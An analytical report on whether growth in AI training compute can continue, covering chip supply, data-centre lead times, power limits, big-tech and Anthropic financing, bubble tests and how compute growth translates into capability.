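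The remaining growth could be slower still. In the broader set of models since 2018, compute grew 4.2-fold a year. Longer runs contributed a factor of 1.53, which leaves about 2.7. To replace a lost 1.4-fold yearly gain, developers would have to multiply the number of chips in a run by about 2.4 a year instead of 1.7. They could build larger data centres faster or spread one run across several sites.

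### A developer's share of the world's chips

A developer's total compute can also be written as a product:

developer's compute = world compute × developer's share

World compute can grow for as long as factories keep adding to it, but a company's share of it cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI illustrates this with a calculation about OpenAI and Anthropic, which together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their combined share is multiplied by 4/3, or about 1.33, each year.

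| Year | World compute | The two developers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% |

The share doubles in about two and a half years, passes 80% before the end of the fifth year and would reach 100% after 5.6 years. But the two would have to slow down earlier, because other companies also need chips, for recommending videos and adverts as well as for rival models. xAI and Google's and Meta's AI labs also want to grow. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five developers together had perhaps 35% to 45% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If all five quadrupled their compute every year, they would use up the rest in about three to four years.

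The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If world compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the latest year measured, OpenAI and Anthropic would reach 100% of it in under four years instead of 5.6.

Once a developer's share of world compute stops rising, its compute can grow no faster than the world's. For the developer to keep growing 4-fold a year, world compute would have to grow 4-fold a year too. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so total spending on them would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year (4 / 1.3). Spending by the largest cloud companies has grown closer to 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI assumes AI investment of about $1 trillion in 2027. If that grew 3.1-fold a year, it would pass $9 trillion in 2029, roughly 8% of the world economy. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI is dramatically speeding up the economy by then.

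Slower investment would not stop compute growth straight away, because a year's purchases add to chips that are already running. The world total roughly tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so buyers added about 13 million that year. If spending had then frozen while chips kept improving by 30% a year, the total would have grown 1.9 times in the next year, 1.6 in the one after and 1.5 in the third. (This ignores chips that wear out.)

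If spending stops rising, long-run compute growth can come only from better chips. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, calculated that the largest training systems grew by a factor of 3.55 a year from 2022 to 2026 and would grow by a factor of only 1.4 a year once budgets stopped rising. At that slower rate, the 2,000-fold growth he projected for 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years to repeat.

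A developer can make its largest training run bigger for a while without more total compute, by moving chips to it from experiments or from serving customers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in the developer's total compute had begun to slow.

### How lead times slow growth

Larger projects also take longer to go from planning to use. Epoch AI estimated these lead times for different levels of investment.

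| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre and a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip plant | 2 years |
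| About $300 billion | A new advanced chip plant | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times matter because investors are reluctant to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Epoch AI expects them to fund perhaps a tenfold expansion, see what it earns and then decide on the next. Compute can grow by a factor of 3.2 a year if each tenfold step takes two years, but only 1.8 if it takes four.

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. In mid-2025 it estimated that OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2 times a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would push the date to about 2035. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold steps, so a one-time delay of a year per step would push the date only to 2032. The rest of the delay comes from Epoch AI's assumption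 that delays accumulate as scale increases. Epoch AI also says the effect might be only half as large.

The assumption that investors wait for results looks doubtful after 2026. Anthropic signed about $900 billion of commitments before anyone could know what most of that capacity would earn. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in Epoch AI's starting trend. Developers can also build data centres faster than usual. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. A chip plant would be hard to speed up as much, because its machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive and installing them takes longer still.

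### The largest data centres, power and chip plants

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), the record for computing power at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months, while the record for electrical capacity has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. The difference implies that computing power per watt grew about 1.4-fold a year.

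At the end of May 2026, Meta's Prometheus site had the most computing power on record, about 760,000 H100-equivalents. If Meta used the whole site for one training run of 8.6 months at 40% of peak speed, the run would use about 7 × 10^27 operations, 14 times the estimate for Grok 4. Construction could therefore slow down for a year or more without forcing growth in training compute to slow.

Epoch AI's list of planned sites suggests slower growth. It showed xAI's Colossus 2 reaching 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and no larger site until October 2027. Meta's Hyperion would then become the largest in January 2028, with 3.7 million. That is growth of 2.2 times a year, whereas the seven-month doubling would require a site of about 6.5 million by the same date. The list may be missing projects that companies have not announced, and a site built as quickly as Colossus could still be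 added. Hyperion's expected date has also moved earlier, from late 2029 or 2030 in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate.

Electricity may become a tighter limit. The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, about twice as much as New York City uses (The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). If compute tripled every year and computing per watt kept growing 1.4 times a year, power demand would reach about 46 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and nearly 100 a year later. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, so most of the plants needed for 2028 would already have to be under construction. Companies can shorten the wait by reopening old plants, as the owners of Three Mile Island are doing.

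Chip plants set a later limit. A reader who replied to Nesov's post split the growth of the largest training systems, about 3.3 times a year, into three factors: computing per unit of chip area (1.35 times a year), production of AI chips (1.65) and the share of those chips in one system (1.5). Chip production could grow at that rate because AI used only 5% to 10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. AI was taking over the rest as quickly as suppliers could provide memory chips and packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. Once AI had taken over that capacity, production would depend on new plants, and the reader expected total growth to be about 1.6 times a year. Another reader thought plant capacity would start to limit growth around 2028.

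The 30% rise in chip rental prices early in 2026 suggests that supply was already short, although it doesn't show whether the bottleneck was memory, power or something else. But supply was still growing fast, as Broadcom's third-quarter shipments showed.

### The surge that OpenAI read as a trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11.5-fold a year. In its chart, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system of 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. OpenAI argued that people should prepare for AI systems far more capable than those of the day. Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years.

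Most of the growth came from using more chips at once. AlexNet trained on two gaming chips for five or six days. Within a few years, a Google project that searched for better network designs used 800 chips for 28 days, which took about 5,400 times as much compute. The number of chips grew 400-fold, while the length of the run grew about 5-fold and the speed per chip less than 3-fold. Early researchers had used only a few chips because they lacked the software and methods to use more. As they solved those problems, they were able to use more of the hardware that companies could already afford.

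OpenAI thought compute growth could continue for several more years. It estimated that the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies could also move chips from serving customers to training. But OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and that past trends alone could not show how long growth would continue.

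Critics concentrated on cost. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) assumed that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that computing prices were falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and a government willing to spend $200 billion in 5 to 6. A thousandfold drop in hardware costs would add only three or four years, so he concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel thought the same data could support the opposite conclusion to OpenAI's. As summarised in *On AI and Compute* (2019), he argued that if recent progress had needed so much extra compute, it would be hard to sustain.

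The trend ended soon after OpenAI described it. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but at the old rate the largest training run of mid-2020 would have used more than 500 times as much. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months until Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would have used more than 50,000 times as much as Grok 4's.

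Epoch AI later collected a much larger set of models. Among the ten largest at any time, it found strong evidence that compute growth slowed around 2018, to 4.2 times a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9). It recommends 4 to 5 times a year as a summary of recent growth. Its preferred fit excludes AlphaGo Zero and an earlier version, AlphaGo Master, because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the growth rate after the slowdown to 3.3 times a year.

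Part of the gap between growth of 11.5 times a year and 4 to 5 times a year comes from OpenAI's choice of systems, because it compared a tiny early experiment with an unusually large late one. In Epoch AI's broader data, compute for the largest models grew 6.9 times a year from 2010 to mid-2020, well below 11.5 even though most of that period came before the slowdown. Epoch AI tentatively explains the slowdown by noting that experiments had been small compared with the chips available, and that growth beyond about 10^22 operations needed dedicated clusters and better hardware. Language models later slowed in a similar way. Their compute grew 9.5 times a year from 2017 to 2024, but growth among the largest fell to about 5 times a year around 2020, once they had caught up with the biggest AI systems of other kinds.

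Growth at the early rate continued for about five years and several generations of chips, so a planner who required several years of data would have wrongly called it lasting. Looking at the cause would have helped more than waiting, because growth that fast, from two chips to hundreds in a few years, is possible only while researchers use few chips.

### Has supply outrun the forecasts?

Companies can respond to a shortage by building more, and since 2018 they have repeatedly spent more than sceptics thought plausible. Three of the forecasts in this section are old enough to test at least partly.

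| Forecast | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | Cost ends the 3.4-month doubling in at most 3.5 to 10 years | It ended by about 2018, long before costs reached his limits |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | The trend breaks within two to three years, if it hasn't already | It had already broken, and growth continued at 4 to 5 times a year |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Longer lead times slow growth in developers' compute | OpenAI planned faster growth in 2026 |

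Lohn and Musser calculated that the cost of the largest run would exceed US GDP in June 2026 if the old trend continued. Falling computing costs would delay this only until November 2026, or May 2027 at the latest. They also expected chip shortages and the difficulty of coordinating many processors to slow growth. They were right that 11.5-fold growth could not last. But they described it as more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, although by their own estimate GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted.

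They soon appeared to have underestimated what companies would spend. They thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as the search for the Higgs boson had cost, about $13 billion. By 2026, one data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic had cost about $35 billion. The comparison is imperfect because a data centre serves many models over several years, but it shows how much budgets had grown. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4, training compute still grew about fourfold a year.

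These cases partly support the view that supply can expand faster than sceptics expect. Supply grew fast enough to sustain growth of 4 to 5 times a year, but never came near 11.5 times. No one has yet tested the limits expected after 2027, when developers may need new chip plants and power stations. Epoch AI concluded in 2024, from conservative estimates of supply, that scaling could bring advances by 2030 as large as those between GPT-2 and GPT-4 if companies were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

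A new chip plant raises world compute and lets every developer grow faster, but it cannot raise a developer's share of that compute above 100% or make a two-year training run worthwhile. It is therefore safer to forecast that growth will slow once developers can no longer gain from larger shares and longer runs than to forecast that the world will run short of chips or power by a particular year.

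## Whether the financing can last

Compute growth can also slow if investors stop paying for it. Developers order chips and data centres years before customers pay for the work those machines will do, so someone has to finance them until then. In 2026 the largest American technology companies began spending more on capital projects than their businesses bring in, so they now need money from lenders and shareholders to keep building at this pace.

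### From customers to chip makers

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) divides the industry into three overlapping groups: hardware makers, cloud companies that own data centres, and AI labs that rent computing from them. Customers pay the labs, the labs pay the cloud companies, and the cloud companies pay for chips and buildings.

Anthropic spent $55 on computing for every $100 that customers paid it in the first half of 2026. Estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) imply that about $15 of this went on serving paying customers and at least $36 on training, research and internal use. Alphabet, which supplies computing capacity, spent about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment and the rest on data centres.

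Investors add money at each stage, and some of them are also suppliers. Daily Sabah reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic in turn has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $114.5 billion with Google. When Anthropic listed in November, it also sold $26 billion of shares privately to investors including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

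Economists call it circular financing when a supplier funds its own customer's purchases. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all renting the cloud company's chips. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. It also owns part of the developer, so the deal may still be a good one. But if the developer fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and a large customer.

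Circular money can pay for only part of Anthropic's contracts. Even if Anthropic spent every dollar from Amazon and Google with the company that invested it, the investments would cover about 30% of the Amazon minimum and 35% of the Google one. Customers already pay for its present computing. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.70 in the third if Sacra's figure of $9.9 billion for compute is right. (Israel National News gives about $5 billion, but that would mean compute costs had fallen since the second quarter, which is hard to believe while Anthropic was adding capacity.)

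### Why the source of the money matters

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it invests. It arrives every quarter without approval from lenders or investors, and at the big cloud companies much of it comes from advertising, shopping and ordinary software, which would survive a fall in demand for AI. Borrowers, by contrast, must repay their debts or refinance them at whatever interest rate lenders then charge. A company that sells shares needs buyers at a price it can accept. A supplier that invests in its customers is spending profits from the same boom, so its support is likely to shrink when they need it most.

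Epoch AI compared operating cash flow with capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. It counted only cash paid for property and equipment, which leaves out new finance leases that cost little at signing but commit a company to later payments. Exponential trends fitted to data from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 put growth at 70% a year for capital expenditure and 23% for operating cash flow. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026.

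If both trends continued after the crossing, outside money would pay for 28% of capital expenditure after one year (1 − 1.23/1.70), 48% after two and 62% after three. Few lenders would accept that for long unless they expected operating cash flow to grow faster.

### The crossing happened

The five companies spent well over their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The table combines figures from *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026), *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) and Oracle. Oracle's quarter ran from June to August.

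| Company | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Difference | Crossing projected by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $42.4 billion | $75.9 billion | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | $58.0 billion | $39.4 billion | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |
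| Oracle | $23 billion | $28 billion | −$5 billion | Already crossed |
| Total | $199 billion | $230 billion | −$31 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |

Capital expenditure at the five companies probably overtook their operating cash flow a little before the projected date. Advisor Perspectives (2026) puts the crossing in the second quarter, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for different starting dates. Alphabet crossed about three quarters early and Meta a year early. Over the first nine months of 2026, the five companies' combined capital expenditure doubled from a year earlier to $556.9 billion, while their operating cash flow rose 29% to $542.9 billion. Murugaboopathy found no earlier case of spending above cash flow in data going back to 2011.

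Some of the third-quarter shortfall won't recur. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up stocks of chips for sale. Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter, so the total could turn positive again then without any change in the trend. The five companies remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over the years they use it.

The companies have already cut share buybacks, their easiest way to save cash, by 83% to $13.6 billion in the first nine months of the year. Alphabet and Meta bought back nothing in that period. Stopping the remaining buybacks would cover less than half of one quarter's shortfall.

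### Plans for 2027 and new borrowing

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, including some leases, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach $1 trillion, while 王 cites an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion. SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, plans to raise its spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*.

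At the third-quarter pace, the four companies generate about $700 billion of operating cash a year. If that grew by 29% again, spending of $1 trillion would exceed it by about $95 billion, and spending of $1.3 trillion would exceed it by almost $400 billion.

The big technology companies have begun to raise money by borrowing and selling shares. Amazon took on $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter, and Alphabet raised $29 billion from debt and $12.4 billion from share sales. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first dollar bonds since 2017. Meta plans to sell $97.5 billion of shares, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Finance.ua reports that the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing the sale. CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026) cites Binance Research's figure of $419 billion for AI-linked dollar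 bonds issued by mid-October, about 90% more than in all of 2025.

The largest companies can afford this for some time. A shortfall of $31 billion a quarter comes to about $125 billion a year. If they borrowed all of it at 5%, each year's borrowing would add $6 billion to their annual interest bill, less than 1% of their operating cash flow. According to 王, the rating agency S&P Global expects free cash flow at these five companies and SpaceX to stay negative through 2027 and recover only around 2029.

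Smaller cloud companies are in a weaker position because they have no advertising or software business to fall back on. Insurance against a default by CoreWeave reached a record price in November, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Oracle needs less outside money than its contracts suggest, because customers have prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of the hardware (Oracle), but those customers have to find that money themselves.

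### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Tallies of Anthropic's compute commitments range from more than $500 billion to about $807 billion, mainly because reporters count different contracts. Tom's Hardware listed the deals named in the October prospectus.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion | No, except on default |
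| Google | At least $114.5 billion | No, unless Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | No, unless Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | No, unless Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Only in limited cases, but it pays only for delivered capacity |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure a site in time |
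| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google and others (later chip deliveries) | $125 billion to $150 billion | Not stated; payment depends on delivery |
| AMD | Probably over $20 billion | No, unless AMD breaks the contract, but there is no fixed amount |

The deals in the table total $782 billion to $807 billion. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, which matches the top of that range. Daily Sabah's figure covers six partners but names only three. The first six rows total $516.5 billion, so Daily Sabah probably left out the deal that Anthropic can cancel and the two without firm amounts.

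The November filing's total of $900.9 billion also covers leases that the prospectus doesn't describe individually. The $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun at the end of June was about twice the amount the company owes Broadcom.

Anthropic must pay about $431 billion, the sum of the first four rows, almost regardless of how much computing it uses. The SpaceXAI contract is far less binding than its size suggests. At full delivery it costs about $3.1 billion a month, so if Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay roughly $20 billion from December 2026 onwards instead of $120.5 billion. SpaceXAI can also cancel, which would leave Anthropic short of chips.

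Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts will cost $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Anthropic's October run rate would have to grow by 27% to match that, which would leave nothing for staff or its other contracts. But the company held $131.7 billion in cash at the end of June and raised about $117 billion more in November, for a total of about $249 billion before any spending since June. That is 55% of the $452 billion due before the end of 2030. To pay the rest, Anthropic would need to set aside about $50 billion of revenue a year.

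In an August case study of Anthropic for Epoch AI, Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier compute.

### The autumn fall in technology shares

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, their largest one-day drop ever, after the company reported negative free cash flow and disappointing advertising sales. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, which covers the largest companies, lost 6.4%, or $2.3 trillion, in its worst session since March 2020 (NDTV Profit's *Wall Street Highlights*). An index of chip makers fell about 12%.

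The immediate cause was political. Democrats had won control of Congress in the midterm elections, and *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) links the fall to votes against data centres two days earlier. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put around 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to The Korea Times. Interest rates had also risen since the late summer, making it harder for the smaller cloud companies to borrow.

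Customers had not cut back. In the quarter before the fall, revenue grew 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's. The fall therefore had more to do with the cost of raising money and the difficulty of getting permission to build than with demand for AI.

Anthropic's planned share sale took place two weeks later. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers had valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after 5 November, with some considering $1.1 trillion. Even so, Anthropic increased the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million and sold them at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. That price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue.

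The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the sale price (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). American share indexes reached seven-month lows around the same time (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Investors were still willing to fund the fastest-growing developer on an unprecedented scale, although about a quarter of the total came from the private sale to suppliers and others. The sale is weaker evidence that investors would fund companies with less revenue or more debt.

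### How economists test for a bubble

A bubble is the part of an asset's price that its expected future earnings can't justify. Economists write this as

price = fundamental value + bubble

A bubble can persist even if investors know about it, as long as they expect to sell at a higher price. Suppose they want a return of 8% a year and think there is a 10% chance each year that the bubble bursts and becomes worthless. The bubble must then grow by a factor of 1.08/0.9 = 1.2, or 20%, in every year it survives. This is why economists look for unusually fast price rises as a sign of a bubble.

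A price-explosiveness test estimates

change in log price = *a* + *b* × last log price + noise

If *b* is zero, the price follows a random walk, perhaps with steady growth, but if *b* is positive, each rise tends to produce a larger one. A share that gains 5% every month therefore counts as normal, while one that gains 2%, then 4%, then 8% looks explosive. Because a boom may cover only part of the data, economists repeat the test over many periods and take the strongest result. The SADF test extends the period from a fixed starting date. The GSADF test also moves the starting date, which helps when the data contain several booms. Both need a higher threshold for significance than a single test, for the same reason that a search over many break dates does.

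In *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011) used a statistical test to date the start of that boom to mid-1995. The Nasdaq Composite didn't peak until March 2000, and even its lowest point after the crash was above its mid-1995 level. So the test correctly identified unusual price growth but would have been a poor signal to sell.

Other tests compare the price with an estimate of fundamental value, check for faster-than-exponential price growth with increasingly rapid swings, measure hype in news and social media, or estimate how long capital expenditure will take to pay for itself. The first test is weak because estimates of fundamental value can vary widely. Professional investors' valuations of Anthropic made within six weeks of each other differed by a factor of 1.8, so the same share price could look cheap or badly inflated.

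In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) combine all these approaches and apply them separately to chips, cloud computing, data centres, models and applications. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. They see strong support for the largest listed suppliers, which have high sales and margins, and signs of a bubble among highly valued private developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. Much of the paper is a review and a plan for future tests, so its conclusion is a judgement about mixed evidence rather than a statistical result.

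Research has found that sharp rises in an industry's share prices make a crash more likely but don't reliably lower average returns. A planner can therefore treat such a rise as a reason to prepare for a funding shock, without knowing whether or when one will come.

### The internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies built networks for a rate of traffic growth that had already ended. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) and later papers, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs estimated that the main American internet networks carried about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 and about 1,500 at the end of 1996. Traffic grew almost tenfold a year over that period, doubling roughly every 110 days, as the web brought the internet to the general public.

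Traffic growth then slowed to about a doubling each year. By the end of 2000, traffic had reached 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month, or 13 to 23 times its level four years earlier. If it had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 25,000-fold over those four years.

Yet people went on quoting the old rate for years. Executives at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, repeated it, and so did a US Commerce Department report in 1998. Network companies mostly kept their traffic data private, so outsiders had little to check the claim against. Investors meanwhile funded several rival networks, each planning to carry a large share of traffic that never came. Better equipment also let each optical fibre carry far more data, which added to the glut. Prices collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002. (WorldCom had also falsified its accounts,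 so excess capacity was not the only cause.)

Growth can last and still lead to a financial bust, as it did with internet traffic. Traffic kept doubling every year, but investors had paid for growth of more than twelvefold a year. Planning now around the 7.5-fold pace of early 2026 would repeat that mistake if the autumn's two- to threefold pace continued.

Today's AI builders are not yet in the same position as the fibre companies of the 1990s. Much of that fibre sat unused from the start, whereas Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply, and chip rental prices rose in early 2026. Anthropic's contracts also depend on much less growth than the fibre networks did, since a revenue run rate only 27% higher would match the yearly cost of its largest deals. But chips lose value much faster than fibre, so an AI company with too much capacity can't wait ten years for demand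 to catch up.

### What a funding reversal would undo

A loss of funding would mainly affect what companies have not yet built. They would cancel optional orders, delay new sites and postpone the largest training runs planned for the following years. These cuts would noticeably affect the wider economy, since Epoch AI estimates that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026.

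Chips already installed would keep running even if their owner went bankrupt. Each H100-equivalent uses 1.1 kilowatts, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 11 cents an hour, while it rents for around $2. Even after a severe fall in rental prices, a bankrupt cloud company's creditors would earn more by renting out its chips than by switching them off.

The stock of chips would also shrink slowly at first if all purchases stopped. If the stock has tripled every year, two thirds of the chips are less than a year old and eight ninths are less than two. Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years. If all chips last that long, only 11% of the stock would be retired within four years of the last purchase and a third within five, with the rest retired in the sixth year.

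Carpinelli and colleagues warn that short replacement cycles could create economic risks over the medium term, because owners must keep finding money for new equipment. But maintaining the same amount of computing power gets cheaper over time. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, replacing a six-year-old chip's computing power costs about a fifth of the chip's original price. Staying at the frontier is much more expensive, so a long funding shortage would slow the leading developers more than it would reduce the world's compute.

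In the short run, a fall in customer demand could free chips for research. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. If customers had halved their use while Anthropic still had to pay for its capacity, it could have increased compute for those other uses by about a fifth.

Lower prices would also let more people use powerful systems. If rental prices halved, a university, start-up or criminal group with a fixed budget could rent twice as much computing. A bust might therefore delay the most capable new models but help many more groups train or run models close to today's best, so falling share prices alone are no reason to expect less danger.

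## What lasting growth says about dangerous capability

Better models can bring in revenue that buys more compute, which can then produce even better models. Lasting growth in revenue or compute is a strong warning of more dangerous models if every step in this loop is quick and reliable, but it may mean much less if one step is slow or weak. Some researchers also expect AI to take over much of the work of AI research, and capability could then speed up without new money or chips.

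### How long one turn of the loop takes

A better model brings in revenue within months. Most of Anthropic's sales come from models less than six months old, and its quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132% just after it released Opus 4.5.

Revenue usually takes longer to turn into compute. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so it ordered much of the compute it used in early 2026 when its sales were less than a tenth of what they had become. A developer that needs compute sooner can rent chips for short periods at a higher price. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that such short-term capacity made up about $5 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter.

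In the second quarter, Anthropic's compute costs were 4 times as high as a year earlier and its revenue almost 15 times as high, according to Hindustan Times. In the third quarter, compute costs were 4.8 times as high as a year earlier and revenue 12.3 times as high. Compute growth therefore picked up a quarter or two after the surge in sales, which is consistent with sales funding it, although higher chip prices explain part of the rise.

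Until recently, Anthropic's revenue could not have paid for its compute, which cost 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Investors covered the difference, so compute can grow before revenue does.

Developers then need months of experiments, training and testing to turn new chips into a new model. They may also choose to wait. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

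One turn of the loop probably takes one to three years: 3 to 6 months for sales, 3 to 18 months for chips, and 6 to 12 months for research, training and testing. Revenue growth may fade before the models it paid for appear, so a planner who relaxes when sales slow may do so just before capability jumps.

### From compute to capability

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their capability by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly.

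Their model has two equations. In the first, time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms *A*:

time horizon = F(A × C)

If *A* is 10, one chip achieves as much as ten chips did with the original methods. The second equation describes how fast the algorithms improve:

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *E* is the compute researchers use for experiments. A higher λ means extra experiments help more, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as methods improve.

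Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If algorithms improve too fast for the supply of experiments, A^β outgrows E^λ and the growth rate falls. It settles where the two keep pace, with *A* growing λ/β times as fast as *E* on a log scale. At current rates of compute growth, this takes only months. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, and F is a power law, then

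growth of time horizon = c × growth of research compute

Both growth rates are on a log scale, and *c* is a constant. In OpenAI's data for 2018 to 2025, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so *c* was close to 1. Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3 times a year. If compute growth fell to 1.8 times a year, which is half as fast on a log scale, time horizons would double every fourteen months.

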